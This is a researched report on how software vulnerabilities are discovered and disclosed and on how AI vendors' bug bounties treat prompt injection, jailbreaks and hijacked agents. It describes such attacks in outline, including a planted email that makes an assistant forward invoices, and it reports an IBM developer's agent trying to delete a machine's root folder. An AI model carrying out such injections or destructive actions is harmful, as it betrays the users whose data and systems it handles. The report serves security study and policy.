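Engineers expect people to report most of a program's ordinary bugs soon after release, because users run into the obvious ones first. To test whether vulnerabilities follow the same pattern, Clark and colleagues matched 700 releases of 38 popular products, including operating systems, browsers and servers, with vulnerabilities disclosed between 1999 and early 2008. They said a release had a "honeymoon" if more time passed between its launch and its first public vulnerability than between the first vulnerability and the second.

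The study found honeymoons in 431 of the 700 releases, or 62 percent. The median wait for the first vulnerability was 110 days. In the median case, this wait was 1.54 times as long as the wait between the first and second vulnerabilities. For major releases, the ratio was 1.8.

The honeymoon effect is real but smaller than its name suggests. If chance alone decided which wait was longer, about half of all releases would have a honeymoon, and in 2004 only 49 percent did. Many of the 700 releases were also minor updates that shared most of their code, so they aren't 700 independent tests. And the study could date only public disclosures, so if an attacker found a vulnerability in the first week and kept it secret, the honeymoon would look longer than it was.

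In 77 percent of cases, the first vulnerability found in a new release also affected older versions. These vulnerabilities had gone unreported, sometimes for years, so they can't have been especially easy to find. Clark and colleagues conclude that attackers need time to learn a system, and that this matters more at first than the quality of the code. Consistent with this, the ratio was almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was in new code as when it was in old code that attackers could already have studied. They suggest three reasons why the second vulnerability is found faster: it may resemble the first, the finder may reuse the same tools, or news of the first may attract other attackers.

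### Discovery over a product's life

A product's popularity might explain the same acceleration. *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (Alhazmi and Malaiya, 2005) describes the total number of known vulnerabilities as an S-shaped curve. The total rises slowly at first because few people search a new product for vulnerabilities. It climbs faster as the product gains users, then levels off as they move to a newer version and fewer vulnerabilities remain to be found.

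Suppose researchers have found *F* vulnerabilities so far and will eventually find *B*. In the model, they find new ones at a rate of *A* × *F* × (*B* − *F*), where *A* is a constant fitted to the data. *F* grows over time and stands in for the product's rising popularity, while *B* − *F* shrinks as vulnerabilities run out. For Windows 95, Alhazmi and Malaiya estimated *B* at about 49 and *A* at about 0.002 per month. This gives about 0.4 discoveries a month after researchers have found 5 vulnerabilities, 1.2 after 25, and 0.4 again after 45.

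They compared this S-shaped model with four others on Windows 95, Windows XP and Red Hat Linux 6.2, which each had between 50 and 118 known vulnerabilities. Only the S-shaped model fitted all three systems acceptably. It did best on Windows 95, which was near the end of its life, while a simpler model did better on XP, where discovery had not yet slowed.

That is weak support for the idea that adoption drives discovery, because the formula doesn't contain the number of users. Anything that makes early discoveries lead to further ones, such as better tools or greater familiarity, would produce the same curve. Alhazmi and Malaiya tested adoption more directly in an earlier model based on the time people spent using a system. They report that it fitted very well, but the usage data were hard to collect. Their models also treat each version as a separate product, even though versions share code.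 Clark and colleagues' data supported an S-shape in general but not the three phases that Alhazmi and Malaiya describe.

### Do vulnerabilities run out?

When the discovery of vulnerabilities slows, the product may have few left, or people may have stopped looking. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) questioned whether searching for vulnerabilities made products safer. When a vendor publishes a vulnerability with its fix, attackers learn of it too and can break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. The Code Red worm, for example, struck about a month after Microsoft had released a patch. If the researcher who finds a vulnerability keeps it secret, it does harm only if an attacker finds it independently.

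Suppose publishing a vulnerability leads to 10 million dollars in losses, and an attacker who found it first would cause the same losses plus another 2 million before anyone noticed (both figures are invented). The expected cost of silence is then 12 million dollars multiplied by the chance that an attacker finds the vulnerability, so publishing is better only if that chance exceeds 83 percent. In a product with thousands of undiscovered vulnerabilities, the chance that two people find the same one is tiny.

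Rescorla reasoned that if researchers were using up the supply of vulnerabilities, they should find them more slowly over time. Using 1,678 vulnerabilities from a public database, he found no clear decline in the rate of discovery for any of four operating systems, Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they first appeared in a product, from 1997 to 2000, and found a convincing decline only for 1999. Even when he ignored biases that exaggerated the decline, it took about three years for half of the vulnerabilities to be found. He recommended moving some of the effort from finding vulnerabilities to installing patches faster and recovering from attacks.

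In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter replied with better data on one system, OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. Rescorla had relied on a database that often listed only recent versions as affected. Rescorla knew of this problem but argued that it would exaggerate a decline rather than hide one. OpenBSD's complete code history is public, so Ozment and Schechter could trace each vulnerability to the version that introduced it. They collected 140 vulnerabilities from seven and a half years and fifteen versions.

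Of these, 87 were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. They estimated that researchers had found about two-thirds of the old vulnerabilities by the end of the period, leaving around 40. It took at least 2.6 years for half of the old vulnerabilities to be found. At least 61 percent of the code in the last version was unchanged from the first, so old mistakes continued to affect the security of the whole system.

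New code didn't clearly become safer over time. The version with the most vulnerabilities per line of new code had added security software, including the encryption library OpenSSL. Ozment and Schechter suspected that more people search such code for vulnerabilities. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Both products had fewer known vulnerabilities per line over time, but their developers did not necessarily write safer code. The newest versions probably look safer than they are, because researchers have had less time to search them.

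None of these studies measured how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of vulnerability fixes in Mozilla's software rose and fell with the number of people making them, so a drop in fixes does not necessarily mean that few vulnerabilities remained. Ozment and Schechter note that several organizations had begun to buy vulnerabilities and that a black market had emerged. Some of the fall in public reports may therefore be due to people selling vulnerabilities instead of reporting them.

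The OpenBSD results still make it hard to believe that the supply of vulnerabilities never shrinks. They don't fully refute Rescorla's argument that publishing could be a mistake even if attackers would eventually find every vulnerability, because a loss years from now matters less than the same loss today. He calculated that, at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, publishing now is justified only if discovery by attackers would do at least about 12 percent more damage than publication. He doubted that it would, partly because secret attacks tend to become known quickly. But a vulnerability that a careful spy can use for years could easily do that much more damage, and his comparison leaves out any pressure that publication puts on vendors to write better software.

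These studies suggest that more people look for vulnerabilities in a product as it becomes popular, usually after a delay. The code gets safer if its developers fix the ones they find and don't add new ones just as fast. Both conditions depend on someone continuing to pay for the work.

### Cheap devices that stayed insecure

Makers of cheap internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers often had no reason to pay for security. In 2016 a program called Mirai took control of several hundred thousand such devices by trying a short list of factory passwords such as "admin." In October its operators used the devices to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic, and many Americans could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large services for hours.

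The devices had spread widely and researchers had warned about them for years, but no one had a practical way to repair them. Many had no automatic updates, so the owner had to learn that a new version existed, download it and install it by hand. Some had passwords that the owner could not change. A maker that earned a few dollars on each camera could not afford to support it for ten years. It had often assembled the software from a chip supplier's code and other old components, and might no longer employ anyone who understood them.

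The 2014 DSHR's Blog post *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, which shares its title with the honeymoon study, discusses the study in the context of connected devices. The study is relevant to these devices because a new camera built from old code may contain vulnerabilities that attackers have known for years.

Camera buyers didn't demand better security, because an infected camera still worked and the losses fell on Dyn, its customers and their users. Microsoft, by contrast, had faced angry corporate customers who could threaten to buy from someone else. Pressure on device makers came mostly from governments, which acted slowly. Britain banned shared default passwords on new consumer devices in 2024, almost eight years after the attack on Dyn.

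### From secrecy to deadlines and bounties

The rules for reporting vulnerabilities also developed in response to damage. In November 1988, the Morris worm disabled thousands of machines, a large part of the internet at the time. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency funded CERT/CC to coordinate the response to such emergencies. CERT/CC passed vulnerability reports to vendors privately and at first generally published nothing until a fix was ready. Some vendors took advantage of this by leaving reports unanswered for months.

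Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing everything they knew about a flaw, often including working attack code. From 1993, many used the Bugtraq mailing list for this. They argued that users deserved a warning and that vendors acted only when embarrassed. Vendors replied that the details mainly helped criminals, and in October 2001, a few months after the Code Red worm, a Microsoft security manager called the practice "information anarchy."

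Nobody had good evidence on whether embarrassing vendors made software safer. Rescorla found no solid data that it did, and some anecdotes of vendors who ignored the embarrassment. The Outlook change is an anecdote of a vendor responding to it, if The Register was right about why Microsoft made the change.

The compromise was a fixed deadline, after which the vulnerability would be made public. CERT/CC adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that searches for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including competitors' products. The team gave vendors 90 days and enforced the limit. In January 2015 it published a Windows vulnerability two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch, and Microsoft complained publicly.

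Payment for vulnerability reports developed separately. Netscape offered rewards for bugs in its browser in 1995, Mozilla started a security bounty in 2004, and Google followed in 2010. Microsoft started its first regular bounties only in 2013, eleven years after Gates's memo. By then researchers could sell vulnerabilities to other buyers, including some who wanted to use them rather than fix them.

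### What carries over to AI

The honeymoon gives companies that buy AI products another reason not to assume that a product with few vulnerability reports is secure. Reports about a new email assistant will probably increase as it gains users, so a buyer who compares it with an obscure competitor by counting reports may choose the less secure product. The connected devices are the closest parallel for a small company that resells access to someone else's model on a thin margin, although the company can fix a hosted assistant without waiting for its customers to install anything.

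The OpenBSD results are harder to apply to AI models. Researchers could gradually reduce the number of old vulnerabilities in OpenBSD because most of its code stayed the same for seven and a half years, and half of those vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to find. AI vendors often replace a model within months. A jailbreak that works on the old model may fail on the new one although nobody fixed it, and one that the vendor had trained the old model to resist may work again on the new one. Years of testing therefore don't reduce vulnerabilities in the same way. The ordinary software around the model, such as the code that checks who owns a mailbox, usually lasts longer, so the OpenBSD results should apply to it.

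Clark and colleagues' results on new code suggest that each new model might get a new honeymoon, a quiet period after its release. But attackers can save their old prompts and try them on launch day. Similarly, researchers found on the day Windows 7 came out that viruses written for XP could still infect it. Weaknesses common to most models, such as susceptibility to prompt injection, also survive from one model to the next. A new model's quiet period is therefore probably shorter than a new operating system's was, although the software studies can't settle this.

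Rescorla's calculation gives different results for different AI products. In his analysis, most of the harm from publishing a vulnerability came from attacks on machines whose owners hadn't installed the patch. Once a vendor has fixed a hosted service, no such machines remain, so publishing does little harm and other vendors can learn from it. If anyone can download and run a model, the vendor can't patch the copies people already have, and publishing a jailbreak may give attackers a method that works for as long as those copies are in use. Keeping the jailbreak secret is also risky, because many people experiment with prompts and someone else may well find it.

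Replacement also complicates the 90-day deadline, which is meant for products that will still exist when it expires. A vendor may retire a model within three months of a researcher reporting a jailbreak, and the researcher then has to repeat the tests on its successor to learn whether the jailbreak still works.

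## Surveys of organizations that build and buy AI

Researchers have surveyed the people who build and buy AI systems to learn how hard anyone was looking for vulnerabilities and what companies did to prevent attacks, because vulnerability counts don't measure either. The answers are easy to misread, since surveys often don't distinguish between concern, written policy and controls in use. At the company that sells the email assistant, for example, a manager may worry about planted instructions, and a written rule may require a review of every AI feature before launch. Neither would have protected the customer's invoices without an approval step in the program itself.

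### Before ChatGPT

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Eighteen of the organizations had more than 1,000 employees. At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of machine-learning models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 organizations said the security of AI systems mattered to their business, but only 6 were ready to assign staff to it, and only 5 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst said such attacks looked "futuristic" and worried more about malware and fraudulent email.

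Of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The paper also lists these 22 as not securing those systems at all, but a company without special tools can still restrict who may change its training data. The paper's introduction gives the number without the right tools as 25 of 28. By either count, most of the organizations were unprepared. The rest of industry was probably worse off, because ten of the 28 were cybersecurity organizations and Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, had limited the study to organizations with relatively mature investments in machine learning.

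Asking people whether they have defenses doesn't tell us much about how well their models are protected either. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports on 15 interviews with people who build AI systems. Thirteen mentioned some defense, and all thirteen named ordinary measures such as passwords and encryption, which do little against an input designed to fool a model. Some also used techniques that made attacks on the model harder, but didn't think of them as security. A yes-or-no question would have counted the ordinary measures as defenses and might have missed these techniques.

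Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners with an anonymous questionnaire. They asked whether anyone had ever circumvented the respondent's AI systems, and 24 people (17.3 percent) said yes. The descriptions were much less alarming than that figure:

- Five described attacks on machine learning, but two of these were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that the respondents doubted anyone had intended.
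- Six described data breaches with no clear connection to machine learning.
- Four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- Nine gave no details or too few to classify.

That leaves three fairly clear cases among 139 people, or about 2 percent. One came from inside the supply chain, where workers hired to label training data sabotaged the labels, fearing that automation would replace them.

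Grosse and colleagues also tested how people rate threats they know little about. They included an invented attack among the real ones, a pattern in the training data that supposedly deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks on average, but some still reported high concern. Surveys that measure only concern will therefore include some concern about threats that respondents know little about.

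The survey's most useful result is that respondents reported more protective measures, on a scale from zero to seven, if they had experienced a circumvention, thought an attack likely, or worked for an organization that was further along in using AI. The organization's size made no clear difference. This fits the idea that organizations add protections as they use AI more and face attacks, but a single survey can't rule out the reverse, because a company that monitors its systems closely will notice more attacks. The scale counted documentation alongside fail-safe plans, so a high score could mostly reflect paperwork.

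### From 37 to 64 percent

The best-known recent figures come from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*. The share of surveyed organizations that assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37 percent in the 2025 edition to 64 percent in the 2026 edition. The Forum collected the answers about a year apart, in the autumn of 2024 and between late August and early October 2025.

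The two groups of respondents differed. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) relied on 321 qualified respondents, and the next edition on 804 from 92 countries. Neither was a random sample. With samples this large, chance alone can't explain the 27-point increase, but a change in who answered might explain some of it. Suppose that 80 percent of large organizations and 30 percent of small ones had such a process in both years (invented figures). For the overall share to rise from 37 to 64 percent, large organizations would have to go from 14 to 68 percent of the sample. That seems unlikely, so much of the increase is probably real.

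The increase is hard to interpret because the question asked only whether the organization had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". A company could answer yes if its staff attack each tool for a week, or if someone asks the vendor to fill in a form. Of the 804 respondents, 316 were chief information security officers, who would often be describing a process they run themselves. The 64 percent also includes 24 percent who assess a tool only once, and a single check of a hosted model may soon be out of date. The 40 percent who repeat their reviews are a better measure of continuing attention.

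The Forum's own publications change the meaning of its results. The World Economic Forum's *Geopolitical tensions, AI and more are complicating the cyberspace* (2025) describes the 37 percent as having "the requisite tools" to assess AI risks, although the question was about a process. The 2026 report says that 87 percent of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. The World Economic Forum's press release *Cyber-Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats* (2026) says the same 87 percent "experienced" rising AI-related vulnerabilities. The figure comes from a chart showing whether respondents thought various risks had increased or decreased, so it measures opinion, which a security officer can hold without having seen an attack.

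### Ordinary businesses

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is much less encouraging. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, roughly when the Forum was collecting its later answers, and the government treats the sample as representative of UK businesses. About 31 percent were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24 percent had security practices or processes to manage the risks, 38 percent planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31 percent had no plans to.

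The 24 percent figure is a little unfair because it includes businesses that are only considering AI, which have nothing to secure yet. But even if every business with such practices had already adopted AI tools, only about 35 percent of adopters would have them, since businesses with the practices make up about 7 percent of all businesses and adopters make up 21 percent.

Business size probably explains much of the gap between the British result and the Forum's 64 percent. More than half of the British businesses surveyed were micro businesses, the smallest category, while most of the Forum's respondents are senior executives. In a 2025 article, the Forum reported that 69 percent of smaller organizations lacked adequate safeguards for deploying AI. The remaining 31 percent is close to the British result. The British question was new, so nobody can yet tell whether small businesses are catching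 up.

The same survey found a similar gap between concern and written policy in ordinary security. Senior managers considered cyber security a high priority at 72 percent of businesses, but only 36 percent had a formal policy on it and 30 percent had carried out a risk assessment. Fifteen percent formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. Malware protection was in place at 81 percent of businesses and two-factor authentication at 47 percent. Low figures for AI may therefore reflect how small businesses treat security in general more than anything specific to AI.

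A review doesn't always change what a company buys. An interviewee at a medium-sized British business had pointed out that a new customer-management system didn't support multi-factor authentication, but the business adopted it anyway. A company that did the same with an AI tool could still truthfully say in the Forum's survey that it assesses tools before deployment.

Security vendors gain from alarming results, and they can produce them without running their own survey. In Business Chief's *Cyber Breaches Survey*, an adviser at the security vendor Huntress describes the British finding as three in four businesses exploring AI having "no security framework around it." Ipsos had asked about practices or processes, which can be much less than a framework. About 69 percent said they had none, and more than half of those planned to introduce some within a year. The few percent between that figure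 and three in four presumably didn't know.

### Developers of AI agents

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at controls by interviewing 35 IBM developers, from different product teams, who build AI agents for users. All of the developers had already worked on their agents' risks, and IBM had an AI ethics board and software for overseeing its use of AI, so they were probably better prepared than most. Some of the researchers also worked at IBM. The researchers counted how many developers raised a subject in conversation, so those who didn't raise it may not have disagreed.

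Fourteen of the developers were concerned about agents leaking company secrets or personal information, and ten about attacks on, or damage to, the tools and data an agent can reach. IBM's cybersecurity team had flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains everything else on the machine. In testing, the same developer found that an attacker could take over the whole system the agent ran on.

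Developers typically wrote an agent's rules into its prompt, the text that tells the model how to behave. One developer saw the agent's ability to break these rules as the central risk. A rule in a prompt is closer to a written policy than to a control, because it works only if the model follows it. It would still count as a restriction in a survey with the question "Do you restrict what your agent may do?"

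Other protections depend less on the model following instructions. Nine developers limited which data and tools the agent could use. One of them kept an agent from combining a confidential sales database with Google Search, so it couldn't leak the data in a query. Eleven filtered the agent's inputs or outputs, and fourteen checked its actions or results, often with a second model. Only seven described requiring users to confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions. Developers lacked reliable ways to test whether their protections worked, so the number of controls in use is a poor indicator of how many attacks would fail.

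### Why the work waits

Lee and colleagues also recorded what kept developers from reducing risks they already knew about.

| Obstacle | Developers who raised it, of 35 |
|---|---|
| Engineering work to build and maintain controls | 22 |
| Risk lies with another team or outside the developer's job | 15 |
| Controls make the agent less useful or accurate | 12 |
| Other business priorities | 10 |
| Time pressure | 9 |
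| Controls add computing time and cost | 6 |
| Teams disagree about priorities | 6 |

Deadlines matter less here than the economic models might suggest, but they are hard to separate from engineering work. That work is a problem mainly because time is short. Controls also need upkeep as attackers invent new prompt injections. The loss of usefulness is a different kind of obstacle because more time wouldn't remove it. One developer turned an adaptive agent into a fixed sequence of steps to make it more predictable, but lost some of the flexibility that had made an agent attractive.

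Unclear ownership has been a problem since the earliest interviews. In 2020, companies that rented machine-learning services expected the provider to secure them, and many security analysts assumed that free libraries from large companies had passed tests against attacks on machine learning. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) found that organizations' structures and goals discouraged defenses in favor of other aims. At IBM, one team's agent depended on a tool with a vulnerability in its code, but the team that owned the tool didn't consider fixing it a priority, so the agent's developers had to look for a workaround.

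Many people in the earlier studies saw no need to act because they didn't expect an attack. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, the most common reason for dismissing poisoning, the manipulation of training data, was that outsiders couldn't reach the data. Others doubted that anyone would bother. These views were often sensible. A company that trains a model on its own clinical studies has little to fear from strangers tampering with the data, but an assistant that reads email from anyone lacks that protection. The IBM developers' obstacles don't include a lack of known attacks, but they had already decided that their agents' risks deserved work.

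The complaint about missing tools has changed more. In 2020, most organizations didn't know how to start. The IBM developers knew of many possible protections, but nine said the field was too new for established practices or expertise, and one said they had no resources at all to learn from. They had trouble choosing among protections and finding out whether the protections worked. Surprisingly, some gave higher priority to risks that nobody yet knew how to fix, such as the many ways an agent can be made to leak data, than to risks with a simple remedy. This makes sense if developers apply the simple remedies quickly, but an easy fix that everyone expects to make later can remain undone.

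Outside pressure helped in some cases. Eleven of the IBM developers ranked risks partly by the legal or financial consequences of breaking regulations, and one ranked leaks of personal data to external tools highly because clients always asked about them. The share of large British businesses that require suppliers to hold some security certificate or accreditation rose from 21 to 41 percent in a year, although only 155 large businesses took part in the latest survey. One such certificate, the government-backed Cyber Essentials, covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and software updates. A supplier can meet all five requirements and still sell an insecure AI assistant, such as one that forwards invoices to outsiders.

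## What AI vendors' disclosure policies accept and refuse

A researcher who discovers that a planted email can make an AI assistant forward invoices will want to know where to report it, whether the vendor counts such tricks as vulnerabilities, whether it pays for reports, and whether it might sue. Vendors answer these questions in disclosure policies, which they publish on their websites or on platforms such as HackerOne that handle reports for many companies. Unlike survey answers, the policies don't depend on what a manager remembers or is willing to admit. Web archives also keep old versions, so anyone can check when a vendor first mentioned AI.

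Piao and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and compared what they found with academic research and reported incidents.

### How the study worked

Many companies advertise AI that they hardly use, so the researchers chose vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm whose customers use the lists to decide what to buy. They used nine categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data-science platforms, and counted each company once. They left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website or sell AI consulting. The sample covers the best-known products well, but it probably makes the industry look better than it is, because small firms that resell someone else's model may not appear in Gartner's lists. The researchers' preliminary check suggested that such firms had not yet written rules for AI.

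For each vendor, the researchers searched the main bounty platforms, the web, and security.txt files, which list a website's security contacts. They found a policy or at least a contact address for 168 vendors. They divided these documents into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor (a promise not to take legal action against security researchers who follow the rules). Forty-eight vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and the researchers split the relevant passages into 422 units and labeled each by subject. Two of them labeled the same 100 units separately and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and one then labeled the rest.

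To trace how the rules had changed, the researchers collected old versions of the 48 policies from the Internet Archive and the platforms' change logs. They used a script to mark the passages that differed and identified 205 changes about AI between 2018 and August 2025.

### Who accepts reports

Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36 percent) had no public channel for reports, although about a quarter of these published a security statement. About 40 percent ran a bug bounty, and 16 percent ran a program that did not pay for reports. The remaining 21 vendors gave only a contact address or similar channel. Model providers did much better than the rest, with 48 percent mentioning AI issues and only 8 percent having no channel. Among data-science platforms, 68 percent had no channel, possibly because attackers find these products harder to reach than a public chatbot.

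Only 18 percent of vendors mentioned AI in their disclosure policies, but those policies tended to be better in other respects. Safe-harbor text appeared in 67 percent of policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of the others. Commitments on response times appeared in 65 percent and 31 percent, respectively. Companies with experienced security teams are more likely to include all three, so mentioning AI probably didn't cause these differences.

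Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors tell researchers what to do with reports of AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively support such reports, for example with definitions and test cases. Another 29, including Apple and Amazon, mostly add AI products or types of flaw to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, directed such reports to an unpaid channel outside the main program.

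The 115 "silent" vendors accept vulnerability reports, but their policies don't mention AI. They may still accept reports about it. Cursor, a coding assistant vendor in this group, had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code on a user's machine. Another 49 of the silent vendors use platforms whose forms now include AI categories, so a researcher can file a prompt injection report without knowing whether the vendor wants it.

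The "restrictive" label, which covers 103 vendors, is a little misleading, because 96 of them are the companies with no channel for any kind of report. The other seven explicitly refused AI reports, though one, the bank Nubank, called its refusal temporary. The paper's counts don't quite match, since it reports that 48 vendors mention AI, but the 46 proactive vendors and the 7 that refuse add up to 53.

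### What is in scope

The researchers counted how often policies explicitly accepted or refused each type of AI flaw. The shares below come from those counts.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Refused | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Poisoning of training data | 6 | 1 | 86% |
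| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These numbers are so small that one more vendor accepting jailbreaks instead of refusing them would have raised the share by 9 points. The overall pattern is clearer. Policies accepted flaws defined by a broken security property in 29 of 32 mentions, flaws defined by a type of attack on the model in 40 of 58, and flaws concerning the model's output in 25 of 50.

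A researcher can therefore make a report more likely to be accepted by describing the harm first. The invoice trick, for example, is a prompt injection, which 4 of 14 policies refused, but it also gives a stranger access to a customer's data, which no policy refused.

Vendors gave several reasons for refusing reports. Eight wanted evidence of real impact, seven considered the behavior normal for a language model, five wanted a problem they could reproduce, and four judged the risk low. Two, including OpenAI, said that no direct fix was possible. Google also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is true inside the product, but a fraudulent letter written with a jailbroken model also affects the people who receive it.

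Rewards for AI vulnerabilities are slightly more favorable. Of the 33 bounty programs that published what they paid for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same prices as for ordinary ones. Of the 13 with separate prices, nine paid more than they did for most ordinary vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI vulnerability than for the most severe ordinary one.

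### Did policies follow adoption, research or incidents?

The first AI-related change to a vendor's disclosure policy on record came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible for rewards. Only a handful of vendors made such changes over the next four years. Seven companies did so in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in 2025 by August.

Academic research alone can't explain this timing. Researchers were asking in 2006 whether machine learning could be secure, and in 2016 they published the first attack that copied a model by querying it. Google and Microsoft were the first vendors to put such attacks in scope, in 2023. Research may still have influenced what vendors wrote, since both their policies and the papers at the main security conferences concentrate on technical attacks such as model copying and poisoning.

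The policies are a poor match for reported incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, contains about 320 incidents involving vendors in the sample. Discrimination and toxic content account for 26 percent of them and misinformation for 15 percent, but only 5 percent of vendors accept reports about such content. The database misses vulnerabilities that vendors fix quietly, so security incidents may have influenced the policies more than these figures suggest.

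Adoption is the explanation that best fits when the policies mention AI. About 70 percent of those mentions date from 2023 and 2024, the two years after the release of ChatGPT, compared with 46 percent for research papers and 45 percent for incidents. Google (2023) published its first criteria for AI reports in October 2023, seven months after it opened its Bard chatbot to the public. According to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), the company opened its generative AI features to bounty hunters in 2023 and explained the rules for language models in more detail a year later.

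The study didn't measure how many people used each product, though, and governments were pressing for the same changes. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would offer bounties or prizes for finding weaknesses in AI systems, or add AI to their existing programs. Google's *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, which announced its expanded bounty, also mentions the company's work with the White House on a public hacking event. Comparing each vendor's launch date, number of users and first AI rule would help separate the effect of wider use from that of government pressure.

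The paper's date for Asana, which makes project-management software, also looks doubtful. The paper says Asana accepted prompt injection reports in 2020, giving the month as March in one passage and June in another, but the term "prompt injection" only came into use in 2022. The paper cites Asana as evidence that vendors responded faster to language-model flaws than to older ones, so that comparison needs checking.

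A study of published policies can't show how vendors treat the reports they receive. The policies don't show how many reports arrive, how quickly vendors reply or whom they pay, and studying them also misses internal testing and the rules of private programs. A vendor with a generous policy may never answer reports. Researchers sometimes publish their correspondence. The blogger rizi85, for example, posted a letter in which Meta refused a reward because the report described a way around the model's safeguards. That refusal was consistent with Meta's policy, but a few letters from disappointed researchers aren't a fair sample.

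### The rules at six large developers

Some of the largest developers have rewritten their rules since August 2025, when the study's data end. OpenAI, for example, no longer belongs to the group that sends all AI reports to an unpaid channel. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a program that pays for reports of attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The attack must work at least 50 percent of the time.

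That requirement makes validation much easier, but it excludes attacks that matter, such as an invoice trick that works 2 times in 100. A vendor could instead ask for enough recorded attempts and base the reward on the success rate and the damage.

Other developers also distinguish planted text that harms someone else from text that only produces odd answers. Microsoft's December 2024 bounty rules for its Copilot assistant exclude prompt injections that affect only the attacker. SecurityWeek reports that Google's AI program of October 2025 excludes prompt injection by name. But the program pays for reports of "rogue actions" and data theft, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, so Google would presumably accept a report that described the invoice trick in those terms. xAI's policy, which an archived copy dates to February 2026, sends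 both prompt injections and jailbreaks to a separate safety address and lists rewards only for ordinary product vulnerabilities.

As of April 2026, Meta's scope page limits reports about language models to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. But Meta's *Payout guidelines* of August 2026 include a small reward for "prompt smuggling", which presumably means getting instructions past a filter.

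Anthropic began paying for ordinary vulnerabilities through a public program on May 7, 2026, when it closed an earlier unpaid one. Flaws in preview and beta features count as "non-core" for a month after release, which presumably means lower rewards and so less incentive to examine features when they are newest and least examined. Anthropic also warns that it will probably close reports of ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool, as duplicates, because it is working on a broader fix. Microsoft similarly excludes patterns for which it is investigating broad mitigations. These exclusions save vendors from paying repeatedly for one underlying weakness, but outsiders can't tell how far the work has progressed.

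None of the public programs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI pays for jailbreaks as such, and neither do those at some smaller companies, including Groq, which runs other developers' models on its own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks in separate programs that researchers have to apply to join. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated March 16, is open all year. It requires participants to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of blocked requests, and use it to get detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. OpenAI runs shorter campaigns. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only its ChatGPT agent, and its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) accepted applications for three weeks.

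Press reports give two of the highest rewards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* covers Google's program, and Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* covers OpenAI's.

| Developer and type of flaw | Highest reward | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: access to users' private content | $130,000 | Meta, August 2026 |
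| Anthropic: universal jailbreak, biology | $35,000 | Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Google: AI products, all types | $30,000 | Infosecurity Magazine, October 2025 |
| OpenAI: universal jailbreak of GPT-5, biology and chemistry | $25,000 | OpenAI, August 2025 |
| xAI: critical product vulnerability | $20,000 | xAI, February 2026 |
| OpenAI: severe safety flaw, including hijacked agents | $7,500 | Briefly, March 2026 |
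| Meta: prompt smuggling | $5,000 | Meta, August 2026 |

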